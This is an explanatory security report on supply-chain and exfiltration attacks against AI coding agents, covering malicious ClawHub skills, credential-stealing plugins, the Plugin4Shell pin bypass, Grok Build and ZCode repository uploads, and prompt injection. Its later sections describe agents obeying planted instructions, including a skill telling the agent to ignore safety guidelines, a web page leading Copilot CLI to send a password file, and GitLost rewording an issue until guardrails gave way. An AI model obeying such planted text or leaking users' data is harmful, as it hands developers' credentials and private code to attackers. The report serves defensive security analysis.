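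The Mac command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, SSH keys, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, includes 703 from ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite.

Most of this campaign was an old confidence trick that worked by getting the user, or the user's agent, to install whatever a skill's instructions required. A few skills exploited the agent's own access. One that posed as a weather tool read OpenClaw's settings file, where users keep the keys for their AI services, and sent the contents to an outside address.

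#### Why the counts differ

News reports put the number of malicious skills in ClawHavoc at either 341 or 1,184. The figures come from two firms that counted different things. The higher figure is from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy.

Koi counted the malicious skills on ClawHub at the time of its audit, around 1 February. Antiy counted every malicious package in ClawHub's historical repository up to 5 February, including those already taken down. The attackers were also uploading quickly, with 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone. Two accounts were responsible for 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy counted.

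Koi's count also rose later, reaching 824 malicious skills by 16 February. The marketplace had passed 10,700 skills by then, so the share Koi had found to be malicious fell from 12% to under 8%.

Other audits differ more. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's figure of about 17%, based on skills from ClawHub's first few weeks, while *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. Two accounts can upload a thousand packages in a week, so the measured share of malicious skills depends heavily on the day of the count and on whether the sample includes deleted skills.

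None of these figures is a count of victims. Antiy found 60 malicious skills still available, with a total of 14,285 downloads, but a download does not show that anyone followed the instructions, and some downloads may have come from security firms.

#### The skill at the top of the ranking

Chang, Narajala and Habler, who work on AI security at Cisco, tested what a malicious skill could do once OpenClaw ran it. They chose "What Would Elon Do?", which had ranked first in the skill repository.

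The skill told the agent to run a command that sent data to a server controlled by the skill's author. It also contained a prompt injection that told the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. OpenClaw ran the command, and the user saw nothing. Cisco's scanner reported nine problems in the skill, two of them critical.

Cisco tested one skill and published the result to introduce the scanner. The skill's ranking is the more worrying part, because somebody had inflated its popularity to get it to the top. Users who install only popular skills are relying on a number that an attacker can fake.

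A skill can steal source code in much the same way. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a demonstration by the security firm Mitiga in which a skill copied an entire codebase in four exchanges with the user and left the audit log empty. The transfer used the same network channels as the agent's ordinary work, so a monitor would have had to distinguish it from legitimate uploads.

### Useful tools that stole keys

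Unlike the ClawHub skills, which were mostly bait, the plugins in two other cases from 2026 did what they promised, so their users had no reason to become suspicious.

#### A package that differed from its source

The npm package codexui-android, which had about 27,000 downloads a week, let developers use OpenAI's Codex through a web page. Eriksen reports in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* that the package was harmless for about its first month. Later versions read the file containing the user's Codex login tokens and sent its contents to an outside server every time the program started. The server's name resembled that of Sentry, a common error-reporting service, so the traffic looked routine.

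The public source code on GitHub was clean throughout. The extra code was only in the file that npm distributed, so a developer could have read the whole repository without finding it.

One of the stolen tokens was a refresh token, which Eriksen says does not expire, so the thief could keep using the account until the owner revoked the token. The Hacker News (2026) notes that OpenAI tells users in its documentation to treat the login file "like a password".

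The same author also published an Android app that installed the newest version of the package each time it started, so it received the credential-stealing code automatically. When Eriksen's company, Aikido, asked for comment, the author wrote that they had lost access to their npm account, then deleted that message and posted another that did not address the findings.

#### Editor plugins that copied API keys

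In June 2026 Aikido also found 15 plugins for JetBrains code editors that posed as AI assistants. They offered chat, code review and similar features, and needed the user's API key for a service such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. When the user entered the key and clicked "Apply", the plugin saved it and sent an unencrypted copy to the attacker's server.

Users gave their keys directly to the malicious plugins, so the theft did not require an agent to make a bad decision. The plugins also offered a paid tier that gave users a working key from the server. Makari (2026) suggests in *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys* that these keys may have been stolen from other users.

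The plugins had almost 70,000 downloads in total, but Makari warns that vendors can inflate such numbers. There is some reason to think they did, because 53,000 of the downloads came from two plugins released on 9 and 10 June, about a week before JetBrains received the first reports on 16 June. The other 13 had been available for up to eight months and had fewer than 17,000 downloads between them.

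JetBrains (2026) removed the plugins, banned the seven accounts behind them and disabled the installed copies remotely. Users still had to revoke their keys.

### What scanners catch and miss

JetBrains had checked all the plugins from its marketplace before publication. Makari says the check included manual review. According to JetBrains, the automated part looked for compatibility problems and was never designed to detect malware. The company has since added rules that flag unencrypted connections, attempts to turn off encryption warnings, and plugins that handle AI keys.

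ClawHub responded to the campaign by letting users report skills, and it hides any skill that three different users report. It also partnered with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. These programs are good at recognising known malware, but a skill with a fake prerequisite may contain no malware. Antiy describes some of the files as phishing text with links, which a scanner can catch only by interpreting the instructions.

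Some scanners now read both a skill's instructions and its code, but malicious skills are so rare that even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. In the behavioural study's set of 98,380 skills, a scanner that caught all 157 malicious ones and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would raise about 980 false alarms, or about six out of every seven alarms.

The measured error rates below include those of Liu, Wang and colleagues' own detector, SkillScan, which combines rules for code with a language model that reads the text.

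| Method | Share of flagged skills that were real cases | Share of real cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Best scanner without running the skill, looking for malice | At most 1.1% | Not reported |
| SkillScan, looking for any of 14 risky patterns | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| Signs of malice in a sandbox, before manual review | 21% (157 of 762) | Unknown |
| Signs of a credential leak in a sandbox, before manual review | 36% (520 of 1,427) | Unknown |
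| Sandbox followed by manual review, looking for malice | 99.6% | Unknown |

SkillScan's figures look much better than those in the first row mainly because it looks for risky patterns, which are an easier target than malicious skills. About a quarter of skills have one of these patterns, while about one in 600 is malicious. SkillScan's 82.5% detection rate applies to skills with risky patterns, not to skills that steal credentials.

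The 99.6% figure depends on human judgment. A sandbox can record that a skill sent a key to a server, but two or three researchers had to read each case to decide whether the skill was entitled to send it. The sandbox results also don't measure how many malicious skills were missed, because the behavioural study did not run the 94,093 skills that had passed the first search.

Manual review at this level is laborious but feasible. Chen and colleagues reviewed about 8% of their sample by hand. At the same rate, a marketplace with 50,000 skills would have to review about 4,200, and repeat the review with each update.

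### Signing

A digital signature lets a computer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. It identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether the publisher is honest. Likewise, JetBrains says its Verified Vendor badge confirms that a real person or company is behind an account but does not guarantee that their plugins are safe.

Signatures are more useful when an outsider takes over an honest publisher's account. The security firm AIR Security says that attackers could use the underlying repositories to take over 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. If a publisher keeps the signing key outside the hijacked account, the attacker's version will have no valid signature, and an agent that requires one will reject it.

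In the codexui case, a signature would have helped only if the author really had lost control of the npm account. A better check is to rebuild the package from the public source and compare the result with the published file. This would have revealed the extra code in the first bad version, whoever added it.

### Pinning, and why an agent must check the pin

Many plugins are downloaded straight from a Git repository that the publisher can change at any time. Red Hat (2026) warns that reinstalling an unpinned Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment. An earlier review of the plugin therefore does not protect against changes made since.

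Pinning is meant to solve this. Git gives each saved state of a project, called a commit, a 40-character hash calculated from its contents, so any change to the files produces a different hash. A marketplace reviews one commit and records its hash, and the agent is supposed to install only that commit.

In September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested a plugin's pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Some hosting services allow a branch, which is a named line of work in a Git repository, to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. As Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains, someone who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch the pinned commit's hash as its name. The agent then fetched the branch's different code, while the pin still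 appeared to be in force.

If automatic updates were on, the user did not have to click anything. The new code then ran with the user's full access. The attacker needed control of the repository of a plugin the victim already used, but pinning is meant to protect users in exactly that situation.

The fix is for the agent to compare the downloaded plugin's hash with the pinned hash and refuse to install the plugin if they differ. Only the agent's maker can add this check. AIR Security, which sells its own vetted plugin marketplace, says other marketplaces could block the branch trick by accepting only hosts that, like GitHub, forbid the branch names it relies on. It says this would not protect Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw.

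*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reports that by 21 September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. GitHub Copilot had no fix then, and Gemini CLI will not get one because it has been discontinued.

### Which check would have caught which case

| Case | Scan of instructions and code | Sandbox run with fake credentials | Signature | Verified pin to a reviewed version |
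|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug print of a token | Often | Yes, if the test reaches that line | No | Only if the reviewer noticed the line |
| Fake prerequisite on ClawHub | Probably | Only if the test installs the "helper" | No | No |
| "What Would Elon Do?" | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| codexui | Only in the published file | Yes, with a fake Codex login | Only if an outsider published it | Yes, for a version from the first month |
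| Key-copying editor plugins | Yes, if it follows where the key goes | Yes, if the test saves a realistic key | No | No |
| Plugin swapped through Plugin4Shell | Not at the original review | Not at the original review | Only if the attacker lacks the signing key | Yes |

A sandbox test with fake credentials does well in the table, but only if it imitates the user closely enough. The JetBrains plugins ignored any key without the right opening letters and length, so a tester who typed "test123" would have seen nothing suspicious.

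Pinning a plugin to a reviewed version keeps any credential-stealing code that the reviewer missed, and it covers only the plugin's own files. The malware behind the ClawHub skills' fake prerequisites was on another site, so the attacker could replace it without changing the skills. Users also can't pin the code of a remote MCP server, because they have no copy of it.

Pinning a skill to one version also delays fixes. If that version has a debug statement that prints tokens, the user will keep leaking them after the developer removes the line, until someone reviews the new version and moves the pin. Quick updates protect better than pinning against skills that leak through negligence, which outnumber malicious ones five to one in Chen and colleagues' sample.

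## Coding tools that upload whole repositories to their maker

A developer who installs no skills or extensions still has to trust the company that makes the coding agent. In 2026, users found two coding tools sending whole repositories to their makers. One was Grok Build, from Elon Musk's xAI, also known as SpaceXAI. The other was ZCode, from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.

In both tools, the framework's code made the copies without needing a request from the model, so the developer saw no permission prompt.

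### Two channels out of Grok Build

Grok Build is xAI's coding agent for the command line. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026), published by a pseudonymous researcher in July 2026, describes a test of version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer account. The researcher sent the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. The Mac trusted the proxy's certificate, so the proxy could decrypt and record every request. The test repositories contained canaries, unique fake secrets or markers that made files identifiable in the recorded traffic.

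The recordings showed two channels, one of which carried requests to the model. When Grok opened a file of fake passwords during a task, it sent the whole file to xAI in one of these requests, with the passwords readable. Any cloud agent does this with the files it reads, unless its maker adds a filter for secrets. In a control run, cereblab told Grok not to read any files, and the canary from an unread file did not appear in the model requests.

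Grok used the other channel to upload a copy of the entire repository and a record of the session, which again contained the fake passwords. The program and its upload records listed the destination as a Google Cloud storage bucket called "grok-code-session-traces", which xAI runs.

To compare the channels, cereblab made a repository of about 12 GB from random files. The model requests in that session totaled 192 KB, so the model cannot have read more than a tiny fraction of the files. The storage uploads reached 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, and xAI's server accepted all of them. The upload was still running when cereblab stopped recording, so the test shows that a little under half of the repository left the computer, but not whether the rest would have followed.

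The uploads also continued when xAI's server was refusing model requests. The free account reached its usage limit partway through the session, but the server still accepted 76 storage requests from the first "too many requests" reply onwards.

### Recovering an unread file

The amount of traffic shows that a lot of data left the computer, but not what that data contained. To settle this, cereblab put a marker in a file named `never_read_canary.txt` inside a real project and gave Grok the prompt "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files."

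Grok uploaded a Git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history. The researcher extracted the bundle from the recorded traffic and rebuilt the project with `git clone`. The rebuilt project had 47 files and all four commits, and the marker was in its file, word for word. The same test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

This is much stronger evidence than the 12 GB test because it requires little interpretation. A request that xAI's server accepted contained the contents of a particular unread file. The test also shows that instructing the model not to open any files did not prevent the upload. Grok may well have obeyed, but the framework around it still packaged and sent the files.

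The evidence has some gaps, most of which cereblab lists. The researcher first concluded that the large uploads had failed, based on a traffic measurement that missed part of what the tool was sending, but withdrew that conclusion when the proxy recordings contradicted it. The tests covered repositories of different sizes, but only the log of the 12 GB run survives. The fake passwords did not look like real access keys, so Grok might have a filter for recognisable keys that these tests did not trigger.

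The recordings show that this code left the computer and that xAI's server accepted it for storage. Users cannot see what happened to it next, and cereblab did not prove that xAI trained a model on any of it. According to The Hacker News, cereblab also does not claim that xAI's staff read the code.

Many projects tell Git to ignore their `.env` file so that nobody commits it by accident. The researcher, cereblab, did not test whether ignored files are uploaded, but a Git bundle contains only what somebody has committed, so an ignored file that was never committed should stay out of it. Its contents could still reach xAI if the agent opened the file during a task. People who ran the tool outside a repository may have exposed more. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who started Grok in their home directory and reported seeing it upload "my SSH keys, my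 password manager database" and personal documents. That is one person's account, and cereblab tested only repositories.

Other tools work without such a copy. In cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but it hit its usage limit before the test on a realistic task was finished. Huxiu's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, says Claude Code covertly reported details of the user's setup to Anthropic, such as their proxy and a Chinese time zone, but not their code. An Anthropic engineer described this as an experiment against account abuse.

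### xAI's account and the "Improve the model" switch

The uploads stopped on 13 July. The researcher tested the same version of Grok six more times and recorded no storage uploads. The settings that xAI's server sent to the program now included `disable_codebase_upload: true`, so xAI had switched the uploads off remotely.

xAI gave its account on X. It said, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." It also said that in the early beta it had retained data by default, except for users with a zero-data-retention arrangement, which covers business teams and some programmatic use. It had turned that default off on 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. Musk promised that everything users had uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted".

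The statement about respecting users' choices is hard to reconcile with cereblab's decisive test. Grok uploaded the repository even though the "Improve the model" switch was off, and the server's settings still included `trace_upload_enabled: true`. An ordinary subscriber who wanted to keep code private would probably have tried that switch first.

xAI's sentence could still be accurate if "data upload" meant some other setting, such as the arrangement for businesses. The researcher did not try every type of account and found no consumer setting that stopped the upload.

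xAI then directed consumers to a command, `/privacy`, that turns off retention and deletes data the tool has already sent. According to cereblab's test, it does not restrict what the tool sends. Retention concerns how long a company keeps data after receiving it, while the complaint was that xAI had received whole repositories in the first place. The Hacker News notes that xAI had not said why it collected them by default, how long it had kept them or how many users it affected.

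Deleting the uploaded data also doesn't undo the exposure of passwords. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) warns that developers may have to replace any access keys and database passwords that were in their repositories.

### Why Git history is more sensitive than current files

Many of those passwords would be visible only in the Git history. If a developer commits a database password in March and removes it in April, the current files no longer contain it, but anyone who has the history can still read it in the March version.

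A repository's history also contains material that people never prepared for outsiders. *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) mentions abandoned branches, internal server names and commit messages. A message such as "temporary fix for the login bypass" could point an attacker to a weakness.

The copy of a repository on a developer's laptop can reveal more than the copy a company keeps on a code host such as GitHub. The hidden `.git` folder includes branches that the developer has not yet uploaded and the reflog, a log of local actions that can help someone find commits the developer has discarded. It may also hold a cache of large files such as images and design assets.

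A repository's commit history is unusually valuable to a company that trains coding models. As Huxiu points out, it records what the code looked like before a change, what the change was and often the reason for it, which is close to the task a coding model has to learn. This gives a toolmaker a motive to collect the history, but it is not evidence of what xAI or Z.ai did with it.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* argues that there was no good reason to upload the commit history. An agent that runs on the laptop can search the history there, for example to find the change that broke a feature, and send the model only the few relevant commits.

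### ZCode's 313 MB archive

Uploads by ZCode, a desktop coding app, came to light because a laptop was short of disk space. The developer ferstar was a paying user, and Huxiu's *400人维权，智谱吞下苦果* (2026) reports that he had recommended the app in a chat group the evening before.

On 18 September, ferstar (2026) reported in *Inside ZCode* that his ZCode data folder took up more than 700 MB. Nearly half of that was one encrypted 313 MB file. According to a status file next to it, ZCode had packed 345 MB from one of his commercial projects into this archive and had failed to upload it 564 times.

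He took the app apart to find out where the archive was supposed to go, and reconstructed these steps:

1. ZCode asks Z.ai's server for permission to upload. The server replies with temporary credentials for a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud, a size limit and a public encryption key.
2. ZCode compresses the project and encrypts it with a new key made for that archive.
3. It encrypts the new key with the server's public key.
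4. It sends the result directly to Alibaba Cloud, which notifies Z.ai that the archive has arrived.

Anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key, in this case Z.ai, can decrypt it. So neither ferstar nor the ZCode app could open the archive on his disk. He argued that a feature for restoring earlier work would keep the key on the user's computer, and that the only reason to keep it solely on the server is to let the server read the code.

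That is a good argument against a restore feature, but a weaker one against a feature that processes code on the server, because such a feature has to read the code. Encrypting the archive for the server protects it from a thief who breaks into the storage bucket without the private key, but not from Z.ai itself.

ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the 42,411 files in the snapshot, so ferstar could still work out what it contained.

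| Part of the snapshot | Share of its size |
|---|---|
| Git's cache of large files | 56.8% |
| Git's stored versions of files and commits | 29.6% |
| Git's log of local actions | 0.2% |
| Current source code and documents | 13.4% |

Git data made up 86.6% of the archive. Most of that was cached large files, so the figure somewhat overstates the share that was ordinary history. The stored versions and commits still took up more than twice as much space as the current code.

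ZCode had filters to keep out key files and anything larger than 1 MB. According to Huxiu's analysis, the program let the `.git` folder through before applying these filters. An old copy of a key in the Git history would therefore go into the archive even if the filters kept out the current key file.

The large archive never left ferstar's network, which he confirmed from his router's records. The only snapshot he could confirm had reached the server was about 15 KB and held 538 files from a public repository, so it exposed nothing secret. Another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the investigation on his own Mac and found at least one snapshot that the server had accepted.

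Some companies report more serious losses. Taiyuan Chengming Technology, which makes office software, says the problem affected six of its workspaces, the largest being 410 MB. Another business customer says ZCode packed and uploaded code and server passwords from its projects, including nine private repositories. Nearly 400 developers joined groups to demand refunds or answers. Huxiu cautions that the extent of the uploads still needs checking, and the companies' claims rest on their own investigations.

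### Settings that controlled something else

ZCode took a snapshot before each user prompt and again when a task finished. In one session, ferstar counted 62 snapshot events. He deleted the 313 MB archive, but about half an hour later ZCode had rebuilt it and recorded failure number 565. He stopped it by locking the folder so ZCode could not write to it.

Huxiu's *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026) reports that ferstar checked two of the app's settings against the code of version 3.12.3 and found that neither prevented the upload, though both had seemed to offer a gentler solution. The table compares them with the settings in Grok Build.

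| Tool | Setting | What it controls | Does it limit what the tool sends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build | "Improve the model" | Use of the data for training | No |
| Grok Build | `/privacy` | Whether xAI retains the data | No |
| Grok Build | `disable_codebase_upload` | Uploads of the repository | Yes, but only xAI can change it |
| ZCode | "Optimise experience" | Use of the data for training | No |
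| ZCode | "Repository snapshot index" | Whether the server indexes snapshots it has received | No |

An upload control keeps data on the user's computer, whereas a training opt-out is a promise about what a company will do with data it already has. An opt-out is the wrong protection for credentials in particular, because a thief who breaks into the maker's storage can use a stolen password whether or not anyone trained a model on it.

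The makers controlled the uploads from their servers. As Feng read ZCode's code, the app asked for upload credentials with every prompt and uploaded a snapshot whenever the server granted them. Z.ai could therefore have started or stopped the uploads without releasing a new version, as xAI did when it switched off Grok's. A user who recorded a tool's traffic one day and found nothing wrong would have learned little about what it would send the next. A network allowlist would not have stopped Grok's uploads either, because in the 12 GB test they went to the same address as the model requests.

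### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised on the evening of ferstar's post. It traced the problem to an indexing feature that supports several functions, including returning to an earlier point in a session and writing project documentation with Repo Wiki. Z.ai said that generating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload of the repository, and that the feature had been on by default when it launched. It also said it destroyed the uploaded data as soon as the page was ready.

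This explains some of what ferstar found, because a server that writes documentation needs the code and must be able to decrypt it. But it does not explain why ZCode took a snapshot before every prompt, including prompts unrelated to documentation.

DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) reports that, according to ZCode's documentation, Repo Wiki does not read Git data and sends only filtered code as needed. If that was already true when ZCode packed the archive, the wiki did not need the Git history, which made up 86.6% of the archive.

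Uploading code to build an index is not unusual. The code editor Cursor uploads every file when it first indexes a project, splits the code into searchable pieces, and afterwards uploads only the parts that change. Cursor has described this process publicly. The checkpoints it uses to undo an agent's edits stay on the user's computer. Indexing can therefore justify uploading all the current files, but it is a poor reason to upload old passwords and discarded branches.

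Somebody at Z.ai evidently knew about the uploads and was improving them before ferstar's post, though the company's apology could leave the impression that the upload was an accident. The change log for a version released on 16 September, two days before the post, had an entry about reducing the memory used by "repository snapshot uploads". The entry later disappeared from the log.

ZCode's privacy policy did not cover the uploads either. Under the policy, Z.ai collected text, files and code that users submitted in conversation, which does not include a background copy of the whole project. ZCode's upload of Git history was a leak by Chen and colleagues' test, because it was both undeclared and unnecessary. Grok's upload probably was too, but cereblab checked only the installation script and the quickstart guide, so xAI may have disclosed it elsewhere.

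Z.ai denies that it wanted the code for training, and none of this shows otherwise. Huxiu's analysis finds the training explanation weaker than it first appears, because a team collecting training data would be unlikely to pay to store hundreds of megabytes of cached images and other large files. Huxiu considers it more likely that engineers reused a general packing routine for a product that already collected data too aggressively. The archive's contents fit that explanation, but Huxiu is inferring motives from a list of files.

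### The fix and the two assessments

Version 3.14.0 of ZCode removed Repo Wiki and the code that uploaded snapshots. When ferstar examined this version, the upload component no longer started, and the server address that used to issue upload credentials returned an error. ZCode still made checkpoints, but they stayed on the user's computer.

Chengming disputes when the uploads stopped and says it detected an upload in the early hours of 18 September. Z.ai did not announce the fix until that evening, so the detection does not show that the fix failed.

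xAI first blocked the uploads with a server setting, a weaker remedy than removing the code. A separate analysis of Grok Build 0.2.99 found that the upload code was still in the program and that only this setting prevented uploads. After xAI published the source, Willison found remnants of the upload code, including a function for uploading session data that now always returns an error.

Z.ai also commissioned two outside assessments. *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (杨, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found no data in the storage bucket. The security firm NSFOCUS confirmed that the bucket and everything in it were gone, and found nothing in version 3.14.0 that could trigger a repository snapshot or send files out.

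On 21 September Z.ai published ZCode's source code. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reports that the company also planned controls against retaining data on the platform through which it sells access to its models. In Stan's *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (2026), ferstar confirms that the upload code is gone and points out that the published repository has only two commits, so the history of ZCode's development is missing.

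### What source code, opt-outs, promises and audits can establish

Outsiders can read the source code to check what the current program is able to send. They also need to know that the program users download was built from that source, which was not true of the codexui package. Even if the two match exactly, outsiders learn nothing about the servers. If a server decides when uploads happen, someone reading the source can find the upload setting but can't tell whether it is on.

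ZCode's missing history would probably show when the upload code first appeared, which versions contained it, and perhaps why the engineers let Git data past the filters. xAI published Grok Build as a single commit, so its earlier history is missing too. Companies have a reasonable motive for withholding their history, since it might contain old passwords, but they could remove those and publish the rest, or at least the versions that made the uploads. Otherwise, outsiders have to find old copies of the program and reverse-engineer them.

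An opt-out is easier to test, at least in part. A user can record the tool's traffic through a proxy with the switch on and then off, and see whether the tool sends less. But if the switch only controls whether the company trains on the data, the traffic will look the same either way, and the user has to trust what the company says it does with the data.

A deletion promise is harder to check from outside, because the user can't search the company's backups or see who opened a file before it was deleted. The promise is still worth having, since deleted code can't leak in a later break-in. When cereblab updated the analysis on 14 July, nobody had confirmed that xAI's deletion was complete.

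Of these measures, only an audit examines the company's internal systems, so it could reveal the most. The assessments of ZCode, however, revealed rather little about the past. An empty bucket doesn't show whether Z.ai destroyed each upload at once, as it said, or deleted months of uploads the day before the auditors arrived, nor whether it had copied the data elsewhere. To find out, auditors would need the storage service's access logs, the records of when Z.ai used the private key, and the backups. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) notes that the full reports, and any past access to the data or decryption of it, remain undisclosed.

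Chengming demanded some of these records in a letter to Z.ai. It gave Z.ai until 10 October to provide operation logs, proof of deletion, and an explanation of where Chengming's data had gone, including whether any had left China. Access logs for a customer's account would be more useful to that customer than the source code is, because they could show whether anyone had opened the customer's files.

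## Planted instructions that make a trusted agent send data out

A coding agent can send out code and passwords even when its maker, its plugins and its user are all honest. To do its work, it reads text by strangers, including web pages, bug reports, error messages and other people's code. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants an instruction in that text. If the agent obeys, it uses the developer's access on the stranger's behalf. The attacker doesn't have to break into the developer's computer, and can plant the instruction in many places, including a malicious skill.

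### Why models confuse instructions with data

The developer's request, a web page and the output of a command all reach the model as text in the same context. The framework marks where each piece came from, and makers train their models to give more weight to the developer's words than to a web page. But this preference is learned, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it every time.

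Databases once had a similar problem. A website that pasted a visitor's words into a database command could run a command the visitor had typed. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately, so the database never treats the words as a command. Today's language models have no equally strict separation, because they process a web page the same way as the user's request.

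Telling the agent to ignore all instructions in outside text wouldn't work either, because following some of them is part of its job. A developer who asks an agent to fix a reported bug wants it to follow the report's steps for reproducing it. One of those steps might be to print the program's settings and paste them into a reply. A colleague could reasonably ask for that, and a stranger trying to steal the settings could use the same words.

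Developers also cannot always spot the danger by looking at the files first. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration with Claude Code by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI. It showed how a repository that looks clean can expose a developer to a reverse shell, a connection that, once open, lets an attacker run commands on the developer's computer without further use of the model.

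### Willison's three conditions

A planted instruction can only steal something under certain conditions. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a post from May 2025, calls them the "lethal trifecta":

- The agent can read private data.
- The agent reads text that an attacker may have written.
- The agent can send information to a place where the attacker can get it.

His example is an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found on an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server. The server let the agent read the user's private repositories, read issues and submit changes. The researchers filed an issue in a public repository, worded as a friendly suggestion for giving the author more recognition. An agent that read and followed the issue would gather private information about the user and publish it.

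Removing any one of the three conditions stops this attack. If the agent can open only public repositories, it may still follow the instructions in the issue, but it has nothing secret to publish. If it reads only issues written by the developer's colleagues, it never sees the stranger's text. If it cannot publish or send anything, it may still collect the private information, but the information stays in the session. The session's text still goes to the model's provider, as with any cloud model, but the attacker can't read it there.

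Removing any of these conditions makes an agent less useful. An agent that can't read private code is of little use to a company whose code is private, and one that can't read outside text can't look up documentation or answer bug reports from the public. The third condition, the ability to send data out, is often the most practical to remove, but even permission to comment on a public page lets an agent leak data.

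The conditions apply to the whole session, so a developer can easily meet them by accident. They may connect an agent to a private repository on Monday and a public issue tracker on Wednesday, and neither connection looks dangerous by itself. Some defences therefore track where data came from and restrict where it can go.

The three conditions also apply only to data theft. An agent that can't send anything out can still follow a planted instruction to delete files or add a vulnerability to the code.

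### The Copilot CLI test

In October 2026, the security firm Adversa AI published a test of GitHub Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line. According to Heaton, the researchers put the agent in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without stopping to ask, and told it to read one web page. The page contained instructions disguised to get past safety filters. The agent worked out what they meant and followed them as if they were its own plan.

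The agent sent the researchers' server the contents of `.env.prod`, a file where many projects keep the passwords for their live systems. The contents arrived 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the computer.

One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Heaton doesn't say how many attempts there were, so the 50% is hard to interpret. The results still show that the attack wasn't a fluke, and that the same agent framework can be safe or unsafe against the same page depending on the model.

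Copilot CLI has an Auto setting that picks the model for the user. Adversa says the user "does not choose, and does not see" which model they get, but whether the model is hidden is disputable. When GitHub (2026) announced the setting in April, it said that users can see which model was used and can switch to a specific one at any time. Still, seeing the model's name is little help to someone who doesn't know which models resist planted instructions. GitHub also said that Auto picks the most efficient model, taking into account the user's plan and the administrator's policies, and that the available models will change over time. A developer who tests the agent one month may therefore have a different model the next.

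#### Whether it is a vulnerability

GitHub reviewed Adversa's report and declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. It told The Register this was because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

This argument has some merit. The user had also turned on autopilot, and the agent stayed within its permissions, which allowed it to read the file and use the network.

An older case suggests that GitHub treats faulty code differently from a model's faulty judgement. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how text in an issue could get the agent in the VS Code editor to read the user's GitHub token from a local file and send it to an outside address. The editor's check for trusted websites wrongly accepted that address, so there was a specific bug to fix. In Adversa's test, the model's judgement failed, which no programmer can correct by changing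 one line of code.

GitHub's argument is weak because a user who asks an agent to read a page has not asked it to obey the page. Developers routinely read unfamiliar web pages without handing over their passwords, and they could reasonably expect the same of a tool sold for the same work. "Untrusted content" also covers nearly everything on the internet, including most documentation, so a user who followed GitHub's advice literally could hardly use the agent for research.

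Heaton replies that if the supplier won't take responsibility for what the agent reads and what it can access while reading, the customer has to. He recommends keeping confirmation prompts on whenever the agent reads something the developer didn't write, and choosing a specific model instead of Auto. The prompts are a weak safeguard for people who approve nearly everything, but in this test a developer who glanced at the command might have noticed that it sent a password file to a strange address.

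### GitLost

The security firm Noma demonstrated a similar attack on an agent that runs on GitHub's servers without a developer watching. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, teams describe a task in plain language, and an agent powered by Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out in response to events in a repository. *GitLost* (Levi, 6 July 2026) describes the attack on one of these workflows.

The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied in a comment. It also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. That setup met all three of Willison's conditions, since anyone could write an issue and read the reply.

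The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent read the issue and fetched the README file from both the public repository and a private one.
4. It posted the contents of both files as a comment on the public issue.

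GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this. Levi tried variations of the request until a small change in wording got the agent to comply instead of refusing. Retrying took only time, because anyone can open another issue.

The attacker stole no credentials and needed no programming skill or access to the organisation, because the agent already had permission to read the private repository. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi calls the agent "a credentialed actor" with access to repositories the attacker can't open. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with a public comment in place of the billing file. A company that searched its logs for a stolen token or a suspicious login would find nothing, since every request came from its own workflow.

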